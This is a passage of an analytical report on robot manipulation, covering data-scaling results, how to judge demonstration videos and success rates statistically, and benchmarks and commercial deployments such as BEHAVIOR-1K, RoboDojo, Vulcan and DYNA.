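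Another option is to generate more demonstrations from existing ones. DexMimicGen turned 60 human demonstrations into 21,000 simulated ones. A real two-handed humanoid succeeded after training on the larger set, but never after training on the original 60.

### Does more data make better robots?

The best public evidence on learning from human video comes from Nvidia. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops, workshops and factories. Software estimated the positions of the wrist and fingers in each frame and converted them into movements of a robot hand, the Sharpa Wave.

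For a smaller second stage, people wearing sensor gloves did 344 tabletop tasks in front of cameras placed like the robot's. This stage used about 50 hours of human data and four hours from remotely controlled robots to connect the broad but noisy video with the robot's own cameras and joints. Finally, the team fine-tuned the policy on 100 robot demonstrations for most tasks.

To measure the effect of scale, Zheng and colleagues left out the second stage and trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. They then measured how well each model predicted hand movements in human videos it had not seen. The error L fell almost exactly in line with the logarithm of the amount of data D:

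L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but that would make the error negative beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. Even then, the trend can't continue forever, because the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours.

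The lower error on human video matters mainly because the robots improved too. Average task completion on the physical robot rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, with no sign of levelling off. The five tasks required skilled finger work, such as separating one card from a deck, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe.

These scores give partial credit, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished the task 71% of the time. In the card task, for example, it got half the points for picking up a single card without placing it anywhere. For most tasks, the team trained two policies per method and tested each ten times. That is enough evidence for a large overall improvement but not for a precise curve. The team says it does not extrapolate beyond the range it measured.

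When the team pretrained a model on wrist movements alone, without the finger data, it did poorly on every task, often closing the hand too early or holding tools too weakly. Video with no record of touch therefore helped the robot use its fingers. One would not expect this from Brooks's argument, but he objected to relying on video alone, and this robot also learned from remote-control demonstrations of each task.

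In a separate test, the team used the full training method but gave the robot only one demonstration of a new task. The robot folded a shirt with 88% success and unscrewed bottle caps with 55%, but its policy had also learned from 100 human recordings of the shirt task and 100 for each bottle.

Generalist AI has used more data but published weaker evidence. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports training on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation. After further training for a set of tasks, the error in predicting the next action falls predictably as the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining grows. The company concludes that robotics is "no longer limited by data."

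The curves don't fully support that conclusion. They plot prediction error on recorded data, which Ross and colleagues showed to be misleading because small errors can take a robot into situations that nobody recorded. A lower error probably means a better robot, as it did in Nvidia's tests, but the curves don't show how much better.

Generalist AI's next model, GEN-1, came five months later and used half a million hours of data. According to The Robot Report, the company claims an average success rate of 99% on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, with about one hour of robot data for each result. If independent tests confirm these figures, they would be strong evidence that scale improves reliability as well as reducing error. However, the company selected the tasks, and it says the model "does not solve all tasks."

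The variety of demonstrations may also matter more than the total hours. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Hu and colleagues in which policies handled new conditions better as the training data covered more places and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same conditions soon stopped helping. Companies that announce only total hours don't disclose how varied their data is.

### Mostly grippers

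These general-purpose policies have made less progress with multi-fingered hands than their task lists suggest. Of the 18 papers on generalist policies in Abuelsamen's survey, eight tested a multi-fingered hand, six reported no results with one, and four did not make clear what they had used. The papers on π0, π0.5 and π\*0.6 are among the six that reported no results. π0's released code represents each gripper of one two-armed robot as a single number.

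The hands in the other papers were mostly simple. Eight of these papers tested a hand, and five of the eight give its number of actuators. Four used a hand with six actuators and one used a hand with twelve, so the median is six. In the papers on reinforcement learning, the median hand has 16 actuated joints. Six is a little over a third of 16, so the difference is smaller than the order of magnitude Abuelsamen at one point claims.

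A five-fingered hand with six actuators has one for each finger and one extra, so most of its fingers can do little more than open and close. It can hold more shapes than a gripper can, but it can barely roll a key between its fingertips. Nvidia's policy is an exception because it controls hands with 22 degrees of freedom each, and its results with cards and syringes are direct evidence of progress in finger control.

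In Physical Intelligence's better-known results, robots have become better at recognizing objects, coordinating two arms, carrying out long tasks and recovering from mistakes, and they learn new tasks from less data. This is useful progress in manipulation, and a robot with good fingers would need these abilities too. But the company achieved it with two-jaw grippers, so it is only partly progress in dexterous hands.

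## What can a demonstration or a success rate prove?

Robot makers usually announce a new ability with a video, and sometimes with a success rate. A video of a finished task proves that the robot did it at least once, under conditions that the camera may not show. That can settle whether a task is possible, as it did when plain grippers completed household jobs that Holson had thought they couldn't do. But a buyer wants to know how often the robot will succeed in another kitchen with no engineer present. To judge that, the buyer needs to know how many attempts the robot made and how much help it had.

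### What a video can leave out

A robot can move in much the same way whether a policy or a hidden operator controls it, so viewers depend on the maker to tell them which it was. An operator may also give only partial help, such as taking over when the robot gets stuck or just choosing the next task. Boston Dynamics' launch video for the new Atlas hand mixed autonomous and remote control.

Speeding up footage hides a robot's hesitation as well as its slowness. In parts of the GPT-6 Astra kitchen video, one minute of film covers 14 minutes of work. If the maker doesn't state the speed, viewers can look for clues in how liquids pour, objects fall or people walk in the background.

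With enough takes, even a poor policy will produce a perfect take, and a clip of it can look just like a clip of a policy that never fails. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten takes (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one in 50.

The starting position can also make a task much easier. If a screwdriver's handle already points towards the robot, the robot doesn't have to turn it round, and if a mug always stands on the same spot, the robot barely has to look for it. Physical Intelligence disclosed that its 97% success rate came from one T-shirt in one starting position, but a single clip would not have shown that.

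People often reset the scene between attempts, and editing can hide these resets. A montage of a robot folding ten towels may leave out the moments when someone picked a towel up off the floor or moved the arm clear of the table. A long uncut shot, such as Figure's hour of package sorting, is therefore much better evidence than a montage of the same length.

Finally, a video cannot show what data the policy was trained on. In Physical Intelligence's key task, for example, only a test with other locks would show whether the robot has learned to use keys in general.

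### Eggs, stitches and apples

Two demonstrations from 2026 involved unusually delicate work. Genesis AI showed its GENE-26.5 system cracking an egg, pipetting and turning a Rubik's Cube, and Agilink showed a robot hand embroidering.

A cleanly cracked egg is good evidence that a hand can break a shell without crushing it. To learn how reliably it does so, one would have to count all the attempts, including the failures. In pipetting, the important result is the volume of liquid, which is hard to judge by eye, so a laboratory would want to weigh the dispensed liquid. A Rubik's Cube demonstration raises the same questions as OpenAI's did in 2019: how many moves the hand completed in a row, how often it dropped the cube, and how the system tracked the faces.

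Embroidery involves a thin needle, soft cloth and thread, but a frame that holds the cloth tight removes much of the difficulty of handling soft material, and a row of identical stitches may need only one well-practised movement. Each stitch is still a fresh attempt, so an uncut video of several hundred stitches would be strong evidence of reliability on that pattern.

Abuelsamen notes that Figure's 2025 post about its Helix system claims that the system controls an upper body with 35 degrees of freedom, including individual fingers, but gives no success rate or trial count for any task.

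A short caption can make a demonstration video much more informative. The Toyota Research Institute has published videos of robots coring and slicing an apple and installing a bicycle rotor. It states in the captions that the robots were working autonomously, that the clips come from evaluation trials and that they play at normal speed. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the videos, reports that success rates on such long tasks were low, so the clips show better-than-usual attempts even though they are honestly labelled.

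### What twenty trials can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, or 90%. Its true success rate, meaning the share it would reach over endless trials under the same conditions, could be a good deal higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for it, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples. For s successes in n trials, its two ends are

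(2s + z² ± z√(4s(1 − s/n) + z²)) / (2(n + z²))

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 18 successes in 20 trials, this gives (39.84 ± 6.51) / 47.68, or about 70% to 97%. At the bottom of that range the robot fails three times in ten, and at the top it fails about once in 36 attempts.

More trials narrow the range, but slowly. Each row below has the same 90% success rate.

| Successes | Trials | 95% interval |
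|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 | 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 | 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 | 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 270 | 300 | 86% to 93% |

Very high reliability takes even more trials to establish. If a robot fails each trial with probability f, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, that chance falls below 5% only after 299 trials, so a company needs about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that its robot fails less than 1% of the time. By the same standard, a perfect run of 20 trials only rules out failure rates above about 14%. A twenty-step household job may require 99.5% reliability per step, and establishing that would take about 600 trials of each kind of step without a failure.

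Some companies now claim 99% success rates. If such a rate comes from 100 trials with one failure, the confidence interval runs from about 95% to 99.8%, or between one failure in 18 attempts and one in 550. DYNA Robotics' 99.4% success rate with more than 850 napkins is much better supported, with an interval of roughly 98.6% to 99.7%.

These calculations assume that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Figure's 237 successes in 420 attempts would give an interval of 52% to 61%, but the attempts took place in 30 homes. A dark room or a thick carpet could spoil several attempts in the same home, so the uncertainty about other homes is probably larger. The interval also can't correct for an easy starting position or a company's choice of which tasks to report.

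### Ranking two policies

Comparing two policies is harder than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. Suppose policy A succeeds in 14 of 20 trials (70%) and policy B in 10 of 20 (50%). Even if both policies had a true success rate of 60%, chance would produce a gap of four or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons.

Chance can also hide a real difference. If A's true success rate is 70% and B's is 50%, B will still tie or beat A in about one in eight comparisons of 20 trials each. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a policy with 17 successes out of 20 is significantly better than one with 10, but one with 16 is not. Twenty trials per policy can therefore distinguish a good policy from a bad one, but they can rarely distinguish between two decent ones.

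Abuelsamen calculates that researchers need 93 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 50% and 70%. They can reduce this number by running both policies from the same starting scenes. Only the scenes where one policy succeeds and the other fails help to rank them. If that happens in 30% of scenes, 57 pairs of trials are enough, for a total of 114 trials instead of 186. On average, about 14 of those pairs would favour the better policy and three the worse one.

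Scoring task progress can reduce the number of trials further. Abuelsamen describes work by Snyder and colleagues in which the team needed 80 trials to establish a difference when it recorded only success or failure, but 18 when it graded each attempt. A plain success rate discards a lot of information. In another experiment, a policy's success rate on a pancake task was only in the teens, even though it picked up the spatula and flipped the pancake every time. But scoring progress requires someone to decide how many points each step is worth, and another laboratory may choose differently.

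Most robot-hand research uses fewer trials than any of these calculations require. Abuelsamen found 39 papers that report how many times they ran each task or condition on a real robot. The most common number was 10 and the median was 15. With so few trials, a lead of ten percentage points over a rival method is weak evidence that the method is better.

### Percentages that measure different things

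Combining results from many papers doesn't reliably make up for small samples, because the papers often measure different things. Abuelsamen found a stated definition of success in 98 of the 113 papers, and no two definitions were the same. Stopping rules also differ. One project, for example, measures how accurately the hand has turned an object when the policy signals that it has finished.

The definition of success can change a result as much as a better policy would. DexTrack scored the same attempts under a looser and a stricter definition, and the two success rates could differ by nearly 20 percentage points.

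A time limit can lower a robot's success rate. In one of Toyota's tasks, the robot had to turn a mug the right way up, and it succeeded more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each attempt at a fixed time, while the person running the physical robot decided when to stop. When Barreiros and colleagues cut the physical attempts off at the simulator's limit, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

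Success rates in simulation depend partly on how the simulator models physics. BimanGrasp, a method for planning two-handed grasps, succeeded 54% of the time in Isaac Gym. When other researchers ran the same grasps in MuJoCo with less friction, about half as many succeeded. Abuelsamen also examines a widely repeated 94% success rate for passing an object from hand to hand. That figure comes from 100 simulated attempts with one short prism, and it includes cases where the prism passed through the giver's hand. A simulated object can also get stuck inside a finger and be unable to fall, so a physical error in the simulator is counted as a successful grasp.

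Simulators can also make a policy look worse. On the same task, AutoEval, a system for automatic robot testing, recorded 6 successes in 50 trials for one policy in simulation and 47 in 50 on a real arm.

Nobody can calculate an interval without a trial count, and only 70 of the 113 papers give one. Of the 89 papers that tested a real robot, 19 don't report how many trials they ran. The number of papers with a trial count may be slightly higher than 70, because Abuelsamen's first pass found only 55 and a second check found 15 more that he had missed. He treats 70 as a minimum.

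### Toyota's blind trials

The Toyota study is the best available example of how to evaluate a robot policy properly. Barreiros and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks makes a policy better at an individual task. They trained what they call a large behavior model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. Roughly 545 hours were Toyota's own, covering 532 tasks, and the rest came from public collections. The model is a diffusion policy that takes camera images, an instruction and the arms' positions, and predicts 1.6 seconds of movement at a time.

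The team compared three kinds of policy with the same design. One was trained from scratch on a single task, one had only broad pretraining, and one was pretrained broadly and then fine-tuned on the task. They ran about 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones, usually 50 real or 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and conditions.

The real trials worked as follows:

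1. The researchers fixed a set of starting scenes for each task.
2. Before each trial, the person running the robot arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image.
3. Every policy attempted the same scene before the operator moved on to the next one. The order was random, and the operator did not know which policy was running.
4. The operator answered yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple.
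5. Other people rechecked about 27% of the trials. They disagreed with the original judgement of success in 2.3% of cases.

Matching the scenes stops one policy from getting easier starts, and testing the policies in random order spreads changes in lighting or equipment across all of them. Because the operators don't know which policy they are testing, they can't favour the new one when they place an apple or judge a doubtful result.

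On tasks in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model beat the single-task policies on average, both in familiar conditions and when the team changed factors such as the lighting, objects or robot station. The results for individual tasks were less clear. The table shows how many comparisons had a statistically significant difference.

| Conditions | Fine-tuned model better | No clear difference | Single-task policy better |
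|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, familiar | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Real robot, changed | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Simulation, familiar | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Simulation, changed | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The fine-tuned model's advantage was clearest when conditions changed, at least in simulation. In familiar conditions, even 200 trials were usually too few to tell the two policies apart on a single task. The fine-tuned model also needed a third to a fifth as much data to learn new tasks.

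Pretraining alone did not reliably help. On the real robots, the model without fine-tuning was clearly worse than the single-task policies in three of eight comparisons and clearly better in none. The team thinks this was partly because the model's small language component made it hard to direct with instructions. Fine-tuned models sometimes did poorly too. In a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 trials the robot never left its starting position.

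The team also reported that, after finishing the tests, it found its program had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team tested a corrected model in simulation. It performed about the same as the original in familiar conditions and better in changed ones. The published results may therefore understate what pretraining can do.

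Many of the differences were detectable only because the study was so large. According to the team's project page, 50 trials generally give a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide. The team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise." They also found that how they scaled the data often mattered more than the changes in model design that papers usually advertise.

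The study's confidence intervals don't account for chance in training, which can make a second policy trained on the same data better or worse than the first. The robots also had two-jaw grippers, although the title uses the word "dexterous." The team aimed for tasks that the policies would complete about half the time, because differences are easiest to see there, so the success rates don't show how useful the robots would be.

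Toyota tested its own models, so its results are not independent, but blind trials remove one important source of bias. The team also published the outcome of each trial in a dataset, *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), which lets others redo the statistics and gives outsiders more to check than most companies with striking videos have provided.

### Shared tests

A careful study inside one laboratory still can't show how that laboratory's robot compares with another's. Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) argue in *ManipulationNet* that a common test needs real physics, wide access and assurance that everyone did the same task and reported it faithfully. They think each existing approach lacks one of these. Simulation lacks real physics, and competitions exclude teams that can't travel to them. Standard sets of objects are real and easy to share, but a paper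 or video gives little assurance that a team followed the rules.

ManipulationNet tries to provide all three by distributing identical kits of objects to laboratories around the world. Each laboratory sets up the task with its own robot. Software issues the instructions in real time and sends the results to a central server, where a committee scores them by the same standard. The physical tasks include putting pegs in holes, picking objects out of clutter and arranging cables, and a separate track tests how well robots understand instructions and what they see. Central scoring should make it harder for a team to report only its best attempt or relax the definition of success.

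Since each team uses its own robot, ManipulationNet compares whole systems. A team with a new robot hand can enter as long as the hand can handle the objects. But if one team beats another, the result doesn't show whether its hand, cameras or policy made the difference.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse and has researchers send their policies to a test site that they can use over the internet. The site has 18 real tasks across three types of robot, with standard lighting, layouts and procedures for resetting the scene. It also has 42 simulated tasks for quicker feedback, and its team has adapted 30 policies to run on the system. Since everyone uses the same robots, a difference in score is much more likely to come from the policy. However, a team that has built a better robot hand gains little unless the site installs it. A non-profit foundation maintains the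 rankings and says it does so without commercial funding.

RoboArena, another project that Abuelsamen surveys, avoids the need for identical test sites. Evaluators at seven institutions ran hundreds of comparisons between pairs of policies without knowing which was which. Both policies in a pair face the same conditions in the same laboratory, so differences in tables or lighting between laboratories matter less. Researchers can combine the wins and losses into a ranking, much as chess rating systems do.

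A ranking shows which policy is better, but not whether the best one is good enough to use, since even that one may fail most of the time. Abuelsamen also points out that RoboArena ran thousands of trials but reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy. Without those, readers can't tell whether a narrow lead is due to chance.

ManipulationNet's approach is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to buy a robot, because it tests the robot, hand and policy together. RoboDojo is better for finding out whether a new training method works. Pairwise comparison can cover more varied places, because laboratories don't have to make their rooms match.

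Researchers still have few good ways to evaluate multi-fingered hands. Abuelsamen's survey includes seven papers on how to evaluate robots, none of which names a multi-fingered hand as its test robot. He proposes a test for such hands, which nobody has run yet. It would take 942 real trials to compare two policies on three tasks. At a minute each, the trials would take about 16 hours, not counting repairs, and he expects a tendon-driven hand to need several days.

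## How well do robots handle objects now?

In late 2026, robots pick warehouse goods and fold towels commercially. In laboratories they can also tidy bedrooms and fold many kinds of clothes, though they often need several tries. In simulated houses, a leading policy finishes about four in ten long chores. People often confuse evidence from commercial use, laboratories and simulations, including when they cite the best-known statistic about household robots.

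### The 12% figure

Robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks," according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The institute repeated the figure in *Inside the AI Index* (2026), giving folding clothes and washing dishes as examples. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* then turned it into a failure rate for humanoids, and contrasted robots' success in the lab with their trouble in homes.

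The 12% figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 simulated household activities. The AI Index itself calls it a simulation benchmark, 44 pages after the 12% claim, and the organizers' announcement, BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Call for Participation*, also describes robots attempting the tasks in a simulator. The word "real" has some basis, because the activities came from surveys that asked people which chores they wanted robots to do, but the houses, the dishes and the robot are all computer models.

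The 12% was also the best score in a young competition, and it did not measure the robots that companies were selling or testing in homes. In the 2025 challenge, teams trained policies on 50 of the activities. The organizers tested the best entries ten times on each activity, from starting positions the teams had not seen. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives the winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, a success rate of 12.4%, or 62 of 500 trials. Five of the 18 teams never completed a task.

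### Why RLBench gives 89%

The AI Index contrasts the 12% with an 89.4% success rate on another benchmark, RLBench, and attributes the gap to the difference between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. However, both benchmarks are simulated, and they differ in task length, task variety and scoring.

The RLBench result covers 18 short tasks, such as picking up an object, stacking things or working a simple mechanism. The best method's success rate on them rose from about 48% in 2022 to nearly 90% in 2025. A BEHAVIOR task can require dozens of such skills in a row, and people took more than six and a half minutes on average to demonstrate each task. A robot that succeeded at 89.4% of short tasks would complete 19 in a row only about 12% of the time, so length alone could produce a gap this large.

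Long tasks also require a robot to keep track of what it has done. The winning team's paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), gives the example of a radio that the robot picks up early in the task and puts back later. The camera images from the two moments look identical, so a policy that uses only the current image can't distinguish them. The team added a component that estimates which stage of the task the robot has reached and corrects the policy when it goes wrong.

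BEHAVIOR tasks are more varied as well. The robot has to move between rooms, remember where it left things and open cupboards. The starting positions of the robot and the objects also change between trials. Even on RLBench, earlier methods did worse when objects could be turned in any direction.

BEHAVIOR has two scores. Full-task success requires the robot to complete every part of the goal. The Q-score, which decides the ranking, gives partial credit for the share of sub-goals completed. If a task requires four plates in a cabinet and the robot puts away three, its Q-score is 0.75, but the trial counts as a failure under full-task success. When a task has several acceptable end states, the Q-score uses the one the robot came closest to. The 2025 winner had a Q-score of 0.26 and a full-task success rate of 12% on the same trials.

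The results behind both averages vary widely by task. Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge* describes some tasks as almost solved, but the policy failed all ten trials of others.

### BEHAVIOR a year later

The 12% figure is now out of date, even for the simulator. The 2026 challenge had 100 tasks, up from 50, and seven simulated houses, up from three. The time limit fell from twice the average human time to one and a half times. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place entry, which fully succeeded in 41.2% of trials and had a Q-score of 0.615. The organizers ran those 2,000 trials on hidden starting positions.

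Another team reports a slightly higher success rate, 454 of 1,000 trials, in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), but it ran the test itself on the published starting positions. The distinction matters because a team that runs its own test could repeat a trial and submit the best attempt, which the rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid. The challenge also replaces public-test scores with hidden-test scores in its final ranking.

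Half of the 2026 tasks were new, so the rise from 12% to 41% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The new tasks may be a little easier, since people needed about six minutes on average to demonstrate the 2026 tasks, compared with more than six and a half in 2025. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) provides a fairer comparison. Its team had a Q-score of 0.260 in 2025, the same as the winner's, and later reached 0.371 on the same 50 tasks with less time. The team came ninth in 2026, with a success rate of 27.3% in its own tests, so the leading teams probably improved more.

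He and colleagues used a world action model, which predicts the next camera images together with the robot's next movements. They fine-tuned it on 200 demonstrations of each of the 100 tasks, about 1,950 hours in total. A second program estimated the robot's progress, and the system switched to specialized versions of the policy for picking, placing, opening and closing. The 41.2% therefore measures how often the simulated robot could do chores it had been trained on, from new starting positions. It doesn't show that the robot could learn a new chore or how well robots can use fingers, since this one had two grippers.

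General-purpose AI models have also done surprisingly well in the simulator, although they are slow. A group called SenseNova built a system in which GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot using notes prepared from demonstrations, according to He and colleagues. In SenseNova's own test, the system completed 37 of the 100 tasks with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task on average. He and colleagues avoided such methods because the challenge required at least one response per second.

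The ninth-placed team also tried Astra on 14 tasks on which its ordinary policy did poorly. Astra's Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. Choosing tasks this way exaggerates the difference, but Astra's score on them was still well above the policy's average of 0.392 on all 100 tasks.

### RoboDojo in simulation and on real arms

Scores were much lower on RoboDojo, the shared test site. By July 2026, Chen and colleagues had tested 30 policies on its 42 simulated tasks. The best policy overall succeeded in 8.8% of trials, compared with 76% for experts controlling the same simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment.

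RoboDojo sorts the simulated tasks by the ability they test. The table shows the best success rate that any policy reached in each group.

| Ability tested | Best policy | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with changed scenes and objects | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precise movement | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Remembering earlier events | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Following instructions for new goals | 1.7% | 79.8% |

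In one memory task, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot must later pick out another of the same kind. Precision tasks include pushing tubes into narrow holes, where a small error in position causes failure. In long tasks, the policies often completed some of the steps but not the last ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to small errors that add up and poor judgement about when to start the next step.

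The tests on physical robots were smaller. Ten policies each made ten attempts at each of 18 tasks, and three evaluators scored the recordings without knowing which policy they were watching. The best was π0.5, an earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, which succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts, or 12.8%. Another policy stacked bowls in seven of ten attempts, but none of the ten plugged in a charger or put the cap on a pen, in 100 attempts at each task.

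Human operators, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice, succeeded every time with the same arms, so the hardware was good enough and the policies caused the failures. The physical and simulated tasks were different, so the 12.8% does not mean that reality is easier than simulation.

RoboDojo's scores are a useful check on company videos, but they underestimate what a determined team can achieve. The policies trained on relatively little data, with about 21 hours of demonstrations for all the simulated tasks and about 18 for the physical ones, or roughly an hour per physical task. Physical Intelligence used up to nine hours for most of its household challenges, and the BEHAVIOR teams had about 20 hours per task. RoboDojo's published rankings also cover mostly open models, with none from Figure or Generalist AI and nothing from Physical Intelligence later than π0.5.

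### Hands with fingers

Results on benchmarks for multi-fingered hands are similarly mixed. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *DexVerse*, a set of 100 simulated tasks that researchers can run with six different robot hands. They trained four kinds of policy on 19 of the tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each, and ran 50 trials per task. The two best policies succeeded 34% of the time on average.

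The averages combine tasks that are almost solved with others that no policy could do. π0.5 lifted a carton with two hands in every trial, and the best policy for opening a stapler succeeded in 92% of trials. No policy slid open a utility knife or pushed a T-shaped block into position. The best success rates were 8% for inserting a pen and 10% for opening a laptop. Yao and colleagues think policies can't learn such tasks just by copying movements, because the tasks require continuous control of force and alignment to within a centimetre.

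Pretraining didn't give the policies an overall advantage. π0.5, which was pretrained on web images and a large collection of robot data, tied with a smaller policy that learned only from the demonstrations. Yao and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped π0.5 recognize objects but not control many finger joints, because the robots in the pretraining data had much simpler movements. This fits Nvidia's finding that pretraining helps with finger control when the data includes finger movements.

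The 19 tasks did not include the benchmark's longest ones, such as making coffee, so 34% is not a success rate for household tasks in general. Tests with physical robot hands remain rare. Yao and colleagues mention one, DexHoldem, which breaks the handling in a game of Texas Hold'em poker into 14 basic skills.

### Epoch's ratings of real tasks

In February, Rivière and Denain rated how close robots were to everyday use on concrete tasks outside simulators. They judged the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, on reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places. The table lists their five levels and the handling tasks at each.

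| Level | Meaning | Handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work, but under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
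| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in real places, but with a limited area or range of duties | None |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and meet its safety and quality standards | Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility |

No handling task was in pilot deployment. Each was either in ordinary commercial use or still in the laboratory, while two of the three navigation tasks, including food delivery, were in pilots.

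The standard for furniture assembly was that a robot build a complete piece of furniture it had not trained on, in at most four times as long as a person would take. The closest attempt was a robot at Berkeley that held wooden planks in position while a person drove in the screws. It handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

Package sorting was closer to commercial use. Figure claimed 95% accuracy for its humanoid over an hour of uncut video. The robot handled soft packages more gently than boxes and turned them so that a scanner could read the barcodes. But it took about four times as long as a worker, and the demonstration included no other types of package.

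Laundry and tidying were rated highly because Physical Intelligence had shown some success in unfamiliar homes. The company says it trained its tidying policy on data from about 104 homes and then tested it in others.

The ratings depend on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. Their definition of cooking, for example, included learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted. An easier definition would probably have raised the rating, since robots had already made omelettes and sandwiches.

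The low rating for cables can also mislead, because it was for work inside a PC case. One research system inserted four types of rigid connector into easy-to-reach ports with a 100% success rate, though it took 27 seconds for each. CATL says its factory robots do similar work with flexible cables. A manager may therefore be able to use a robot for one repetitive job long before robots can do the task in general.

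### New results since February

Figure's September test in 30 unfamiliar homes is the most relevant new evidence on tidying and laundry. It was larger than most household tests and measured complete tasks. It confirms that a robot can do some of this work in a new home, but a 56% success rate is low for a product. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot priced at around $20,000 would need to be more than 90% reliable at laundry and cleaning to open up a large consumer market. The test was also a company trial, not a service that households were using, so it doesn't justify moving either task to pilot deployment.

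The kitchen robot directed by GPT-6 Astra does not raise the rating for kitchen cleaning either. It fetched things and threw out food, which is progress on a different part of the problem. The kitchen cleaning task includes loading and starting a dishwasher, putting clean items away and removing debris from the cooking surfaces.

Generalist AI claims an average success rate of 99% on practised tasks that it chose itself. This claim would justify a higher rating for some industrial tasks only if outsiders confirmed it in a working factory or warehouse.

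### Paid work

The clearest commercial success is warehouse picking. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robotic arm, takes items from storage pods and puts them into compartments. It can handle books, bottles and fragile things like a bag of sweets. Rivière and Denain report that it works at close to human speed. When it can't handle an item, it calls a person.

In interviews, the roboticists who put reliability in such warehouses above 99% said it might be as high as 99.9%. These were general estimates, not published measurements of Vulcan. At 300 items an hour, a robot that fails once in 100 items needs help from the people on call three times an hour, and one that fails once in 1,000 needs it about once every three hours.

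Boston Dynamics' Stretch has the simpler job of unloading heavy cardboard boxes from containers onto conveyor belts. It apparently does this faster than people, and the clothing company Gap uses it in warehouses. An employee has to bring it to the right container. Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $500,000.

DYNA Robotics has the best evidence of sustained work with soft materials, although all the figures are its own. Its robot folded napkins for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, averaging about one every 1 minute and 42 seconds. DYNA puts this at roughly 60% of a person's speed, which would mean that a person needs about a minute per napkin. That seems slow unless the fold was elaborate, so the speed claim deserves some caution.

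The towels come from a separate commercial deployment at Monster Laundry. DYNA says its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, or about 2,200 a day, and that 99% passed the quality check. The other 1% would be about 2,000 badly folded towels, but a laundry can easily refold them. The deployment is stronger evidence of usefulness than the 24-hour run because customers were waiting for the results.

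According to Stanford HAI, Figure's earlier humanoid robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of operation, or about 72 parts an hour. These totals don't measure the robot's reliability, which would require a failure rate or a count of human interventions.

### Why uniform work comes first

The successful robots' work is uniform in different ways. Vulcan handles a wide variety of items, but its arm stays in one place and always moves things between pods and compartments, in an area without people. DYNA's robot can work in different places, including an office lobby and a car park, but its paid work is folding simple items that are nearly all alike. In a home, the rooms, the objects and the jobs all vary.

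Uniform surroundings help a learned policy because most of what it encounters resembles its training data. A warehouse can keep its lights and shelves the same for years, whereas people at home often move things around. In RoboDojo, the best policy overall, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, scored 22 out of 100 for task progress in familiar simulated scenes. Its score fell to 1.6 when the researchers changed the background, lighting, clutter and objects.

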